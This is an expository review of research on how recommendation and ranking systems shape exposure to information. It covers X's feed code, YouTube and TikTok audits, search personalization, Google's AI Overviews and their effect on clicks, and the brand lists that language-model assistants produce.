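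In the 2025 code, those multipliers were gone or no longer ran. The ranking model still received each author's subscription status, but the code didn't show how much this affected ranking. X had also added Grok, its own large language model, to label posts. One label records whether a post leans left or right. A code comment describes this label as for metrics only, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking step that used it. They couldn't see Grok's instructions or the live settings, so they couldn't tell how strongly its other labels, such as "spam" and "low quality", affected what users saw.

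X published a new system in January 2026. In documentation quoted by PPC Land, its engineers wrote that they had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A model built on Grok's architecture now predicts what each user will engage with from that user's history. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the published code less transparent than it first appears. People reading it cannot see whether the model has learned from data to favour one group of authors, as they could if a written rule did so.

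X has kept adjusting the system since. In July 2026 it began boosting posts from accounts that follow each other (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). In August it published its ranking weights, in which a predicted reply counted for 5.0 points, down from 13.5 (*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*). That might reduce the reward for provoking people, though a reply's weight matters only relative to the other weights. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user's unofficial reading of the code, reports that the penalty for posts likely to get a "not interested" response grew from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 by December. In October Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) describes the effect on feeds as uncertain.

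X has also changed its chronological feed. Before the change, X's help page *For You Home Timeline Recommendations* told users they could always see unpersonalized posts in reverse chronological order by choosing the Following tab. In November 2025 X began using Grok to rank that tab too. "You can still access unfiltered chronological if you want," Musk wrote in the announcement, quoted by NDTV. But in February a writer for the small technology site PiunikaWeb (2026) could not find the setting in the Android app, apparently because the account was unpaid, although X's website still had it.

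X has also changed which tab opens first. Fortune (2023) reported that in January 2023, after complaints, Twitter let its website reopen on the tab the user had last used. Social Media Today reports that the app now opens on "For you" even for people who left it on "Following". A user who wants the chronological feed that served as the experiment's baseline in 2023 therefore has to switch tabs and then find a setting. Researchers repeating the experiment would have to make sure that participants in the chronological group had done both.

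## YouTube: separating the algorithm from the viewer

Gauthier and colleagues could measure the effect of ranking on X because every user also had an unranked feed. Outside researchers studying YouTube have had to build the comparison themselves, with automated accounts or a copy of the site. Most of them were testing whether YouTube's recommendations lead people step by step into extremism, a more serious accusation than narrowing their options.

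### The rabbit-hole claim

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the best-known version of the claim that YouTube steers viewers toward extremes, writing in the *New York Times* in 2018 that its algorithm "appears to constantly up the stakes". In Tufekci's examples, videos of Trump rallies led to white supremacist rants, and videos about jogging led to ultramarathons. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish this "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become increasingly extreme, from a filter bubble, in which they only offer more of the same. A viewer in a rabbit hole would therefore lose moderate videos from their own side as well as videos from the other side.

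Researchers cannot test the claim with viewing logs, because viewers and recommendations influence each other. Suppose a man watches one video against gun control in January and twenty in June. YouTube may have recommended more of them, or his interests may have changed for other reasons and YouTube adjusted its recommendations to match. The logs would look the same in both cases. They also omit the recommendations he ignored, and they can't show what he would have watched without recommendations.

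### What YouTube recommends to automated accounts

One solution is to replace the viewer with a program whose behaviour the researchers control. For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated viewers, known as sock puppets. Each watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, for 30 seconds per video. It then recorded the first eight recommendations on its homepage and followed the "up next" suggestion 20 times in a row. To place videos on a political scale, the researchers looked at who had tweeted them and which well-known partisans those people followed.

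| Category of homepage recommendation | Sock puppets trained on very-left videos | Sock puppets trained on very-right videos |
|---|---|---|
| Very left | 33.6% | 4.3% |
| Left | 23.6% | 10.0% |
| Centre | 19.8% | 17.0% |
| Right | 14.6% | 20.7% |
| Very right | 8.4% | 48.0% |

Most recommendations matched the sock puppet's side, but the homepages were much more varied than the videos it had watched, which all came from one category. The effective number of categories in the average homepage was about 4.6 out of five for very left sock puppets and 3.8 for very right ones. A single homepage of eight videos would usually be less varied than this average. The first recommendation was more one-sided than the rest, coming from the sock puppet's own category 58.0% of the time on the very left and 65.5% on the very right.

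Following the "up next" trail barely changed how extreme the videos were. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average slant of like-minded videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 on the very left and from +0.77 to +0.79 on the very right. The share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers listed as problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of the sock puppets encountered at least one. But that list was broad, including socialist and religious conservative channels alongside QAnon and white identitarian ones.

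Haroon and colleagues also found signs of a right-wing bias. Sock puppets that had watched equal amounts of very-left and very-right material got mostly right-leaning homepages. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 automated accounts, reached the opposite conclusion. The two teams used different political categories, which may explain part of the disagreement.

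### Counterfactual bots

An audit like this shows what YouTube recommends to an account with a particular history, but not whether a person with that history would have chosen something more extreme or less extreme. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, addressed this by giving automated accounts the viewing histories of real people. They drew 125 histories of 120 videos each from a panel of 87,988 US desktop users. Of the 125 histories, 32 were almost entirely centrist news and 93 included heavy far-right viewing.

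Suppose one history belongs to a retired electrician who watched far-right commentary and some fishing videos. Each video has a partisan score, zero if neutral and positive if right-leaning. Four accounts watch the electrician's first 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube has the same information about each account.

The accounts then behave differently. The control account watches the electrician's next 60 videos, which have an average score of 0.15. A second account clicks the top suggestion in the sidebar 60 times and ends up with an average of 0.09. The other two choose at random, one from the sidebar and one from the homepage. For the account that follows the top suggestion, the calculation is:

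viewer's preference = score of the viewer's own path − score of the recommended path = 0.15 − 0.09 = 0.06

The result is positive, so the electrician chose more partisan videos than someone who followed every recommendation would have seen. If the second account had averaged 0.20, the result would be −0.05, and the recommended videos would have been further to the right than the ones the electrician chose. An ordinary audit would record only the 0.09, correctly showing that YouTube recommended right-leaning videos to this account, while a viewing log would record only the 0.15. Researchers need both numbers to tell whether following the recommendations makes viewing more or less partisan.

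In the real experiment, the estimated gap was positive under all three rules: 0.029 for the top suggestion, 0.016 for random sidebar choices and 0.047 for random homepage choices. These differences are modest, since the standard deviation of video scores was 0.08. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found a similar pattern for far-left viewers.

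They also tested how long YouTube's recommendations keep reflecting an abandoned interest. Accounts with far-right histories switched to a centrist's videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

The gap does not completely isolate the viewer's own choices, because the electrician chose the last 60 videos on a site full of recommendations, and years of earlier recommendations may have influenced their tastes. The experiment therefore compares a selective viewer with a passive one, not YouTube with and without a recommender.

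A lower partisan score also doesn't necessarily mean wider choice. The researchers scored channels of many kinds, so replacing political commentary with fishing videos can lower the average as much as adding moderate news. They also found no consistent effect of recommendations on how popular the watched videos were.

### Letting people choose from controlled recommendations

Studies that use automated accounts can't measure how recommendations affect people's opinions or choices. Liu and colleagues therefore built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments on it with a total of 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each subsequent video from four real YouTube recommendations. Some participants were shown two videos that agreed with the one they had just watched and two that opposed it, while others were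 shown three that agreed and one that opposed it.

The one-sided recommendations led to more one-sided viewing. Averaged across the three experiments, the liberal share of the videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals with the three-to-one split than among liberals with the even split. Among conservatives, it was 12 points lower with the three-to-one split. If people had clicked at random, the difference would have been about 12 points. It would have been smaller than the 25-point difference between the splits themselves because a single click on an opposing video reverses the next three-to-one split. The recommendations therefore had about half as much effect on liberals as they would have had on people with no preference between the sides, and about the same effect on conservatives.

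In every group, participants slightly preferred videos from their own side, choosing them 4 to 5 percentage points more often than random clicking would predict. The experiment is the clearest evidence from YouTube research that narrowing the recommendations narrows what people watch, because the researchers assigned the recommendations at random and let people choose among them.

The one-sided recommendations hardly changed attitudes. They produced only two statistically significant shifts in policy opinion, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues simulated a rabbit hole by assigning some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos and others a sequence that stayed equally extreme throughout. The increasing extremity had no detectable effect on opinions. But sessions in the first three experiments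 lasted only 23 minutes on average, so those experiments provide little evidence about the effect of watching such videos for years.

### Subscriptions and links from other sites

For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded what people watched on YouTube and what it recommended to them, using a browser extension that 1,181 US participants installed between July and December 2020. They used experts' lists to identify "alternative" channels, such as Joe Rogan's, and extremist ones, such as white supremacist David Duke's.

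| | Alternative channels | Extremist channels | Mainstream news channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who watched any | 15% | 6% | 44% |
| Views from people subscribed to a channel of that type | 92.9% | 84.7% | 62% |
| Views that began outside YouTube | 52.4% | 46.6% | 41.7% |

Subscriptions distinguish the audiences more clearly than outside links do. About half of the views of alternative and extremist videos came from other sites, including search engines, email and social media, compared with about two-fifths of the views of mainstream news.

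Chen and colleagues also counted rabbit holes, strictly defined as cases where a participant followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching, without subscribing to any channel of the new type. This happened to 3.0% of participants and accounted for 0.01% of video views. But when people were watching an alternative video, 47.9% of the recommendations were for other alternative videos.

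A subscription doesn't show how someone first found a channel. A YouTube recommendation in 2017 could have led someone to a subscription that still brought them back in 2020, as with the accounts people followed on X. Chen and colleagues accept that the most susceptible people may have become radicalized before their study began, and describe their count as a lower bound.

### Why the results differ

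Some of the findings are more compatible than they seem. YouTube can recommend mostly right-wing videos to a right-wing viewer, as Haroon and colleagues found, and still recommend milder videos than that viewer would choose, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues found.

Scripted accounts also aren't selective the way people are. The sock puppets accepted every "up next" suggestion, and 36.1% encountered a problematic channel, while only 3.0% of Chen and colleagues' participants went down a rabbit hole. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the channel lists differ and the first counts recommendations seen while the second counts those followed. But most people ignore most suggestions, so few may follow a path that an algorithm makes available.

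In 2019 YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend less "borderline" content. The company reported that people then spent 50% less time watching such content through recommendations, but Chen and colleagues say nobody had independently checked that figure. All the experiments described here took place after the change. They are good evidence against a strong rabbit-hole effect on YouTube in the early 2020s, but they cannot show that Tufekci was wrong in 2018.

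In Chen and colleagues' data, 0.6% of participants, about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. An average across all users could hide even a large effect on them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues deliberately included more heavy viewers, but their most extreme group still had only 17 histories.

### TikTok and YouTube Shorts

TikTok's For You feed plays one video at a time, so users have less to choose from than on YouTube and mostly decide whether to keep watching. An automated account that watches or skips videos therefore imitates a TikTok user more closely than it does someone browsing YouTube.

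The strongest recent audit is Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues' *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026). In 323 week-long runs, accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia watched Democratic videos, Republican videos or neither, and then received more than 280,000 recommendations. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did, mostly attacks on Democrats.

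Likes, views and other public measures of engagement did not explain the difference. But Ibrahim and colleagues could classify only the 26% of recommendations that had English transcripts. The training videos also differed, since most of the Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while more of the Republican ones belonged to independent creators. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) argues that outside audits can describe what accounts see but should draw only limited, correlational conclusions without the platform's cooperation. That caution applies here because the skew could come from TikTok's algorithm or from the supply of videos.

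A later audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), found a tilt in the other direction. It used a language model to decide which videos 68 accounts would watch and like. In January 2026, four accounts that watched left-wing and right-wing videos equally received mostly left-wing ones. Both results would fit a feed that promotes criticism of whichever party holds the presidency, though neither team tested this explanation.

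Pecher and colleagues also found that some subjects nearly disappeared from the feed. They trained accounts on a single contentious topic, then had them also watch any cooking videos that appeared. Cooking gradually took over the feeds of accounts trained on vaccines or climate change, and the climate accounts saw only six climate videos between them in 15 days. Accounts trained on US politics, however, kept seeing more political videos than cooking videos. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) reports a similar shift on YouTube's short-video feed, where recommendations moved almost immediately from the Taiwanese election and the South China Sea towards entertainment. Such a shift narrows the options of someone who wanted to keep following the subject, even though it is the opposite of a rabbit hole.

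TikTok users can also push a topic out of their feeds, although it may return. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied one account's viewing history onto several others, much as Hosseinmardi and colleagues had done on YouTube, and then varied how each account behaved. In one test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for those that skipped them and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not Interested". In a longer series of 15 runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, some accounts later started watching the topic again, and it returned in 11 runs after skipping and in five after "Not Interested". Users can reach the "Not Interested" button only through the share menu or by holding a finger on the video.

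## Web search: from a page of links to a single AI answer

Unlike TikTok, which plays the next video automatically, a search engine starts from words the user types. Two people can therefore see different results either because the engine personalizes the results or because they phrased their queries differently. Since 2024, many Google results pages have opened with an answer written by a language model, and some people read it without opening any links.

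### How far results differ between people

One of Pariser's examples of a filter bubble came from search. During the Egyptian revolution, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests, while others got links to travel agencies. Google had started personalizing results for all users in 2009, even those without an account.

*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017, extending a 2013 paper) describes other reasons why results can differ. Search companies constantly update their indexes, may hold different versions in different data centres, and test changes on some users. An earlier query can also affect the next one. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, Google included results about the chain in Hawaii.

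Hannák and colleagues controlled for these effects and had 200 people with Google accounts run the same queries. On average, personalization changed 11.7% of the results, or about one on a page of ten, with more changes near the bottom of the page. For 100 Bing users, it changed 15.8%. Results for queries about politics, news and local businesses varied most.

To find the cause, the researchers created accounts that differed in only one respect, such as profile, browser, or search and click history. Only the user's location and being logged in measurably changed the results. This is evidence against a strong "you loop" in the search engines of the time, although an invented history may reveal less about a person than years of real searches.

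Later audits have had mixed results. According to *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of searches about the Israel-Palestine conflict, some earlier researchers found no significant personalization by political profile, but more recent studies suggest that a user's politics can influence the slant of results, especially in the top news listings. Most of these researchers compared web addresses and paid less attention to what the pages said.

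### What Google showed and what people followed

Hannák and colleagues gave everyone the same queries, whereas *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023) studied people's own searches. A browser extension saved about 333,000 Google results pages from 276 US participants in 2018 and 459 in 2020. The researchers also recorded which results people followed and which sites they visited overall.

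They scored each news site by who shared it in a large panel of Twitter users, from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). The table shows the difference in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| News sites | Partisan gap, 2018 | Partisan gap, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited overall | 0.206 | 0.134 |

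In 2020, the results Google showed strong Republicans and strong Democrats differed in partisan lean by about as much as the *Washington Post* differs from the *New York Times*. The gap was more than twice as large for the results they followed, and larger still for all their visits to news sites. Strong Republicans also generally visited more unreliable news than strong Democrats, though Google did not show them more of it.

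Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' own choices, more than Google's selection, drive exposure to partisan news. Their comparison of the results users saw with the results they followed supports this well, because the researchers could see the page people were choosing from. The figure for overall visits is weaker evidence, because people also reach news sites through Facebook, YouTube and other services with recommenders, so those visits do not reflect unaided choice.

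The comparison would also not detect a tilt shared by all users, like the one on X. Robertson and colleagues cite earlier audits in which Google returned much the same mainstream national outlets for a given set of queries. This could narrow everyone's results without widening the partisan gap.

### Narrow queries

The small differences in what Google showed people largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for demographics and the wording of queries. But the wording of a query can reflect a person's opinions. Someone who suspects that coffee is unhealthy may type "caffeine health risks" and get ten accurate pages about risks, while someone who thinks it is healthy may type "caffeine health benefits" and get ten different pages. Each person sees only one side of the evidence, even though the search engine works the same way for both.

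Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They first asked 768 people what they believed about six topics and what search term they would use to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way. These tended to match the person's beliefs, but the correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24. When 713 other people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% said they had picked a term to confirm what they believed, so the match was apparently unintentional for most people.

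The researchers then assigned search terms at random, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". After the participants searched Google, the two groups' opinions differed by 1.39 standard deviations on nuclear energy and by 0.29 on crime rates, with the other four topics in between. In a check on the caffeine study, people who saw identical results under different search terms formed similar opinions, so the results had caused the difference, not the wording of the assigned term.

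ChatGPT had a similar effect. For the same pairs of terms, people who read its reply to one term differed from those who read its reply to the other by about half a standard deviation in their views on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though the replies also acknowledged the opposing view. The replies came from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and newer models may balance their answers differently.

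One-sided results can also affect what people choose. Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then pick an energy drink to take home. In the benefits group, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% in the risks group.

Narrow queries influence people's beliefs less when people choose their own search terms, because many of those terms are neutral. In another caffeine study, two people who started one point apart in how positive they were about caffeine were still 0.64 points apart after searching with their own terms, and 0.55 points apart if the researchers had them search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". The direction of people's own terms accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64, so beliefs persisted mostly for other reasons.

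Leung and Urminsky also tested remedies. A second search did not help, though that study had only 130 participants. Asking people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search roughly halved the difference between groups. Changing the results was more effective. People who used a custom search engine that alternated results for their own term with results for a balanced term came away with a more positive view of caffeine than people who saw only results for their own term. A chatbot told to cover several perspectives also produced different beliefs about ageing and mental ability from one told to give the most relevant answer.

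In both cases, people rated the broader material as equally useful and relevant. This suggests that a search engine could show more sides of a question without annoying its users. But each participant saw only one version, so they couldn't compare, and a shift in belief doesn't prove that people became better informed. Some narrow queries are also deliberate, since a patient whose doctor has warned them about caffeine may want only the risks.

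### AI summaries and clicks

In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries that appear on many results pages, usually with links to some of the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed browsing data that the Pew Research Center collected from 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an overview.

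| What people did next | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The overviews may not have caused these differences. Google showed them more often for questions and longer queries, which people may be less likely to follow up anyway. The differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the form of the query and each person's habits, but the researchers acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause. They retrieved the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so the pages they analysed may differ from those some people saw.

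A randomized experiment has since confirmed that overviews reduce clicks. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 US users of Chrome install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension removed the overviews for one group and moved the other results up so that the page looked normal. Another group saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered an overview, people made an average of 0.61 clicks on unpaid results when it was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible, a fall of 38%. Searches without any click were 33% more common with overviews. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8% and the increase in searches without a click at 34.5%.

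People did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more. The loss occurred mainly when the overview was at the top of the page, and the first three results lost the most. Cited sources received only about 8% of all clicks. This is compatible with Pew's 1%, which is a share of page visits. In Pew's data, cited sources got about one in nine clicks on pages with an overview.

Fewer clicks don't necessarily mean people were worse off. Someone who looks up the boiling point of ethanol and reads it on the results page has succeeded without clicking. Search engineers call this good abandonment. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) reports a change to a ranking model that improved click measures while the predicted rate of good abandonment fell. But in Agarwal and Sen's survey, people with overviews did not report finding information more easily, or rate the results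 more highly, than people without them. The overviews seem to have replaced visits to other sites without making searchers noticeably more satisfied.

An AI overview leaves the links on the page, but people consider fewer of them. Similarly, people are less likely to consider a hotel that appears low in Expedia's results.

Chatbots lead to even fewer website visits. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was handling a fifth as many web searches as Google. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked US households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. It found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The comparison is rough because a session can contain many questions and some ChatGPT tasks, such as drafting a letter, don't call for a website. But over the ten months, 74.4% of the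 households that used ChatGPT never followed a recorded link from it, while 9.6% of Google users never followed one from Google.

When Shi and colleagues added all households together, the visits that did come from ChatGPT were less concentrated on a few sites than those from Google, but this was not true within individual households. Different households apparently visited different specialist sites, which made overall diversity higher, but there was no sign that each household visited a wider range of sites.

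### Effects on the supply of pages

Fewer visits to publishers' sites could eventually leave searchers with less to find. According to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), page views from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025 across the sites tracked by the analytics company Chartbeat. Chatbots supplied less than 1% of page views. AI summaries probably don't explain the whole decline, but if small sites close because of it, searchers will lose options that changing the ranking can't restore.

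AI search may benefit some sites, however. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) finds that Google's AI search increased engagement on the discussion site Reddit, particularly with posts about personal experience. A summary can give the dose of a medicine, but readers who want to know what taking it is like may still read the discussion. The gain was smaller with a more interactive AI interface, which could answer more of those questions itself.

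### Which sources the answers use

AI answers draw on different sources from those on an ordinary results page. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) ran 4,706 queries through Google's ordinary search and five AI systems. The typical AI Overview linked to about nine pages, close to the ten on an ordinary results page. One version of GPT-4o that could answer with or without searching usually cited none. On average, 53% of the sites an overview used were missing from Google's top ten results, and 27% from the top hundred.

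Other comparisons also find little overlap. In *Navigating the Shift* (2026), GPT-4o cited no site from Google's top ten for more than half of the queries. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compares the hundred sites that each system cited most. The overlap with ordinary Google results was 68% for AI Overviews but only 25% for OpenAI's search. Reddit appeared in ordinary results for 42% of that paper's queries and in AI Overviews for 7%.

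Researchers disagree about whether AI search favours popular sites. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, collected 2.8 million results in 243 countries and found that AI search linked to the 1,000 most visited websites more often than ordinary search did, and to obscure sites less often. Kirsten and colleagues found a slight difference in the other direction: 34% of sites linked in AI overviews were in the top 1,000, compared with 38% for ordinary results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) also reports that overviews and Google's Gemini were less likely to use popular sites. The studies used different queries, countries and popularity rankings, and the four-point gap that Kirsten and colleagues found could easily reverse with a different mix of queries.

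Measures of concentration in AI answers also need to be compared with ordinary search results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that 25 sites accounted for 28% to 32% of citations by ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and 16% of those by Microsoft's Copilot. Ordinary results can also rely heavily on a few sites. In the queries analysed in *Answer Bubbles*, Wikipedia appeared in 81% of ordinary results pages and 28% of overviews.

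### Many sources, one answer

An AI answer can draw on more sources than a reader would open. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people opened fewer than one result per search on average, even when the overview was hidden, so they could learn more from an answer based on nine pages than from clicking.

Yet systems that draw on more sources do not always cover more ideas. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to identify the main concepts in each system's output. For a typical query, the titles and snippets on an ordinary results page covered 78% of the concepts, and the AI systems covered between 71% and 78%. The first five ordinary results usually reached high coverage. On the queries where the systems agreed least, many of which were ambiguous, ordinary search covered 67%, overviews 55% and the GPT-4o version that rarely searched 48%. For example, someone who types "what is an example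 of inequality?" may be asking about income or algebra, and a list of links can include results for both.

A list of results also lets users see when sources disagree. For a set of questions that could be answered with yes, no or something in between, all ten ordinary results agreed only 16% of the time. An AI system combined such material into one response, and gave a mixed answer in 26% of cases. Some of the disagreement on a results page comes from outdated or mistaken pages, which a good answer should leave out. But a reader who sees only the answer can't tell whether it has omitted an error or a serious objection.

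The answer can also change within minutes. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated the questions five minutes later, between 9% and 27% of the answers changed category, depending on the system and its settings. Asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, Google's overview first answered no, then yes. Two people who ask the same question can therefore get opposite answers even without personalization, and neither will know that the other answer was possible.

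The best evidence that AI answers can widen what people read comes from an experiment at the *Washington Post*. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on 37,561 readers who used the newspaper's search function in October and November 2024. Some saw only the usual results, while others also saw an AI answer above the results that cited up to five articles from the newspaper's archive.

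| Effective number of topics | Usual results | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Whole audience | 44.4 | 46.4 |

The ten most popular topics fell from 40.7% to 36.7% of the average reader's consumption. Readers also had more in common, because more of them encountered topics widely read in the other group. Individual diversity, aggregate diversity and shared reading all rose, contrary to Pariser's thesis.

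For these figures, Lee and colleagues counted every answer shown as read and inferred its topics from the articles it cited. When they counted only the articles people opened, individual readers' range of topics did not differ significantly between the groups, though the audience as a whole still read more widely. The gain for individuals therefore depends on how carefully people read the answers. An answer might also mention a cited article in half a sentence and leave out most of its content.

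The figures for individuals cover only readers who read at least two articles or answers. The AI answers probably led some people to reach that minimum, so the two groups may not be fully comparable, as with Spotify's podcast listeners. The result still held when the researchers equalized how much each person read.

The *Post* experiment also avoided the loss of clicks that Google's overviews cause. Readers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened 6% more articles in total. But every link led to the same publisher. Lee and colleagues point out that when a service such as Google draws on many publishers, people could read about more topics but visit fewer outlets.

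### Selective exposure in conversation

People can explain their views to a chatbot and ask follow-up questions, so their opinions have more chances to influence the answers than they would with a short search term. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, an early test of this, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) compared ordinary web search with a conversational search tool they built, which retrieved documents and wrote answers from them. According to *ConSearcher* (2026), a later paper on search in online communities, participants did research for essays on controversial questions, such as whether US cities that limit cooperation with immigration authorities should receive federal funding.

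People who used the conversational tool sought out more material that agreed with them, and their opinions became more polarized. When the researchers built an opinion into the model, the bias could get worse if that opinion matched the user's. Aral and colleagues attribute this partly to the format, in which the user hears a single voice. Their data fit that explanation, since the text of AI results varied less than that of ordinary results in every category of query, even after a model paraphrased both to remove differences in style.

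The results from Sharma and colleagues and from the *Washington Post* are compatible, because a reader can encounter more topics while hearing fewer opinions on each. The settings also differed, since the *Post*'s readers were looking for news, while Sharma and colleagues' participants were forming an argument on a divisive subject, where a wish to be proved right probably matters more.

The effect of a conversational tool also depends on its instructions, since Leung and Urminsky's two chatbots had different effects despite using the same model. The study tested only a single query, so it isn't clear whether a balanced first answer would still help after ten follow-up questions on a subject the user feels strongly about.

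## AI assistants that recommend and buy products

Someone who searches an online shop for "cordless drill" gets pages of listings. An AI assistant usually answers the same request with a few brands, so a user who looks no further sees only those. Some assistants can also place the order.

### Where the short list comes from

An assistant that answers without searching the web relies on its training text, so it more easily recalls brands that people write about often, whatever their quality. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) suggests that training assistants to give helpful, even-handed answers may counteract this by rewarding them for naming several plausible brands instead of one.

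If the assistant searches the web first, its answer also depends on which pages the search returns. Brands it would otherwise have recommended may be replaced by others. An assistant built into a shop, such as Amazon's Rufus, works mainly from the shop's own catalogue.

A budget or purpose stated in the request also rules some products out. Some assistants remember earlier conversations, so a person who once mentioned living in a small flat may see different vacuum cleaners from a neighbour who typed the same request. Paid placement can also affect the list, as can deals that let an assistant sell only some merchants' goods.

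Even when all of this stays the same, asking twice can produce different lists, so a single answer is only a sample of what the assistant might have recommended. A language model writes its answer a piece at a time and usually picks each piece at random according to its probability. For example, "Milwaukee" might have a 30% chance of being the first drill brand named, and whichever brand comes first changes the odds for the second.

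### The same question, forty times

Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, call the short list that a model produces in reply to a request the generated set. They measure a brand's place in it by asking the same question many times in separate sessions. Brand recommendation probability is the share of the n lists in which brand b appears among the first k names:

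BRP@k = (lists with b in the first k places) / n

A second measure, mean reciprocal rank, also takes account of position:

MRR = (1/n) Σ 1/rⱼ

Here rⱼ is the brand's rank in list j, and a list without the brand adds zero. A brand that always comes fifth has a BRP@5 of 1 and an MRR of 0.2. A brand that comes first in one list out of five and is missing from the rest has the same MRR, but its BRP@5 is 0.2. Most people who ask once will not see the second brand, so readers need to consider the two measures together.

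Researchers also need a list of competing brands from a source other than the model, so they can see which ones it leaves out. Malthouse and colleagues took theirs mainly from market data. They asked six models for brands of cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and boat cruises, 40 times per model and category, which gave 1,200 lists of up to five brands. The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with web search off.

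For drills, DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi each had a BRP@5 of 1. Each list held only five names, so these five brands filled every list from all six models. Asking again, or asking a rival company's model, changed only the order of the brands. Five cat food brands and five cruise lines also had a BRP@5 of 1, but the cruise figures can't be exact because Disney Cruise Line had an MRR of 0.015, so it must have taken one of the five places in at least a few lists.

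Many well-known brands never appeared, including Craftsman and Black+Decker drills, L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer jackets, and Braun and Philips coffee makers. Each category had 240 lists, so a brand with a 1% chance of being named in each list would still be missing from all of them about 9% of the time. The missing brands may therefore be recommended very rarely rather than never, but the difference matters little to an individual shopper.

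Malthouse and colleagues found little sign that the models simply favoured the best-known brands. They measured brands' salience, a market-research term for roughly how readily a brand comes to consumers' minds. Carnival and Royal Caribbean had the highest salience among cruise lines and ranked high in the recommendations. But Viking, with a score of 70, was also prominent, while Disney, with 111, hardly appeared. For drills and jackets, the models favoured expensive brands such as Milwaukee and Arc'teryx over mass-market ones.

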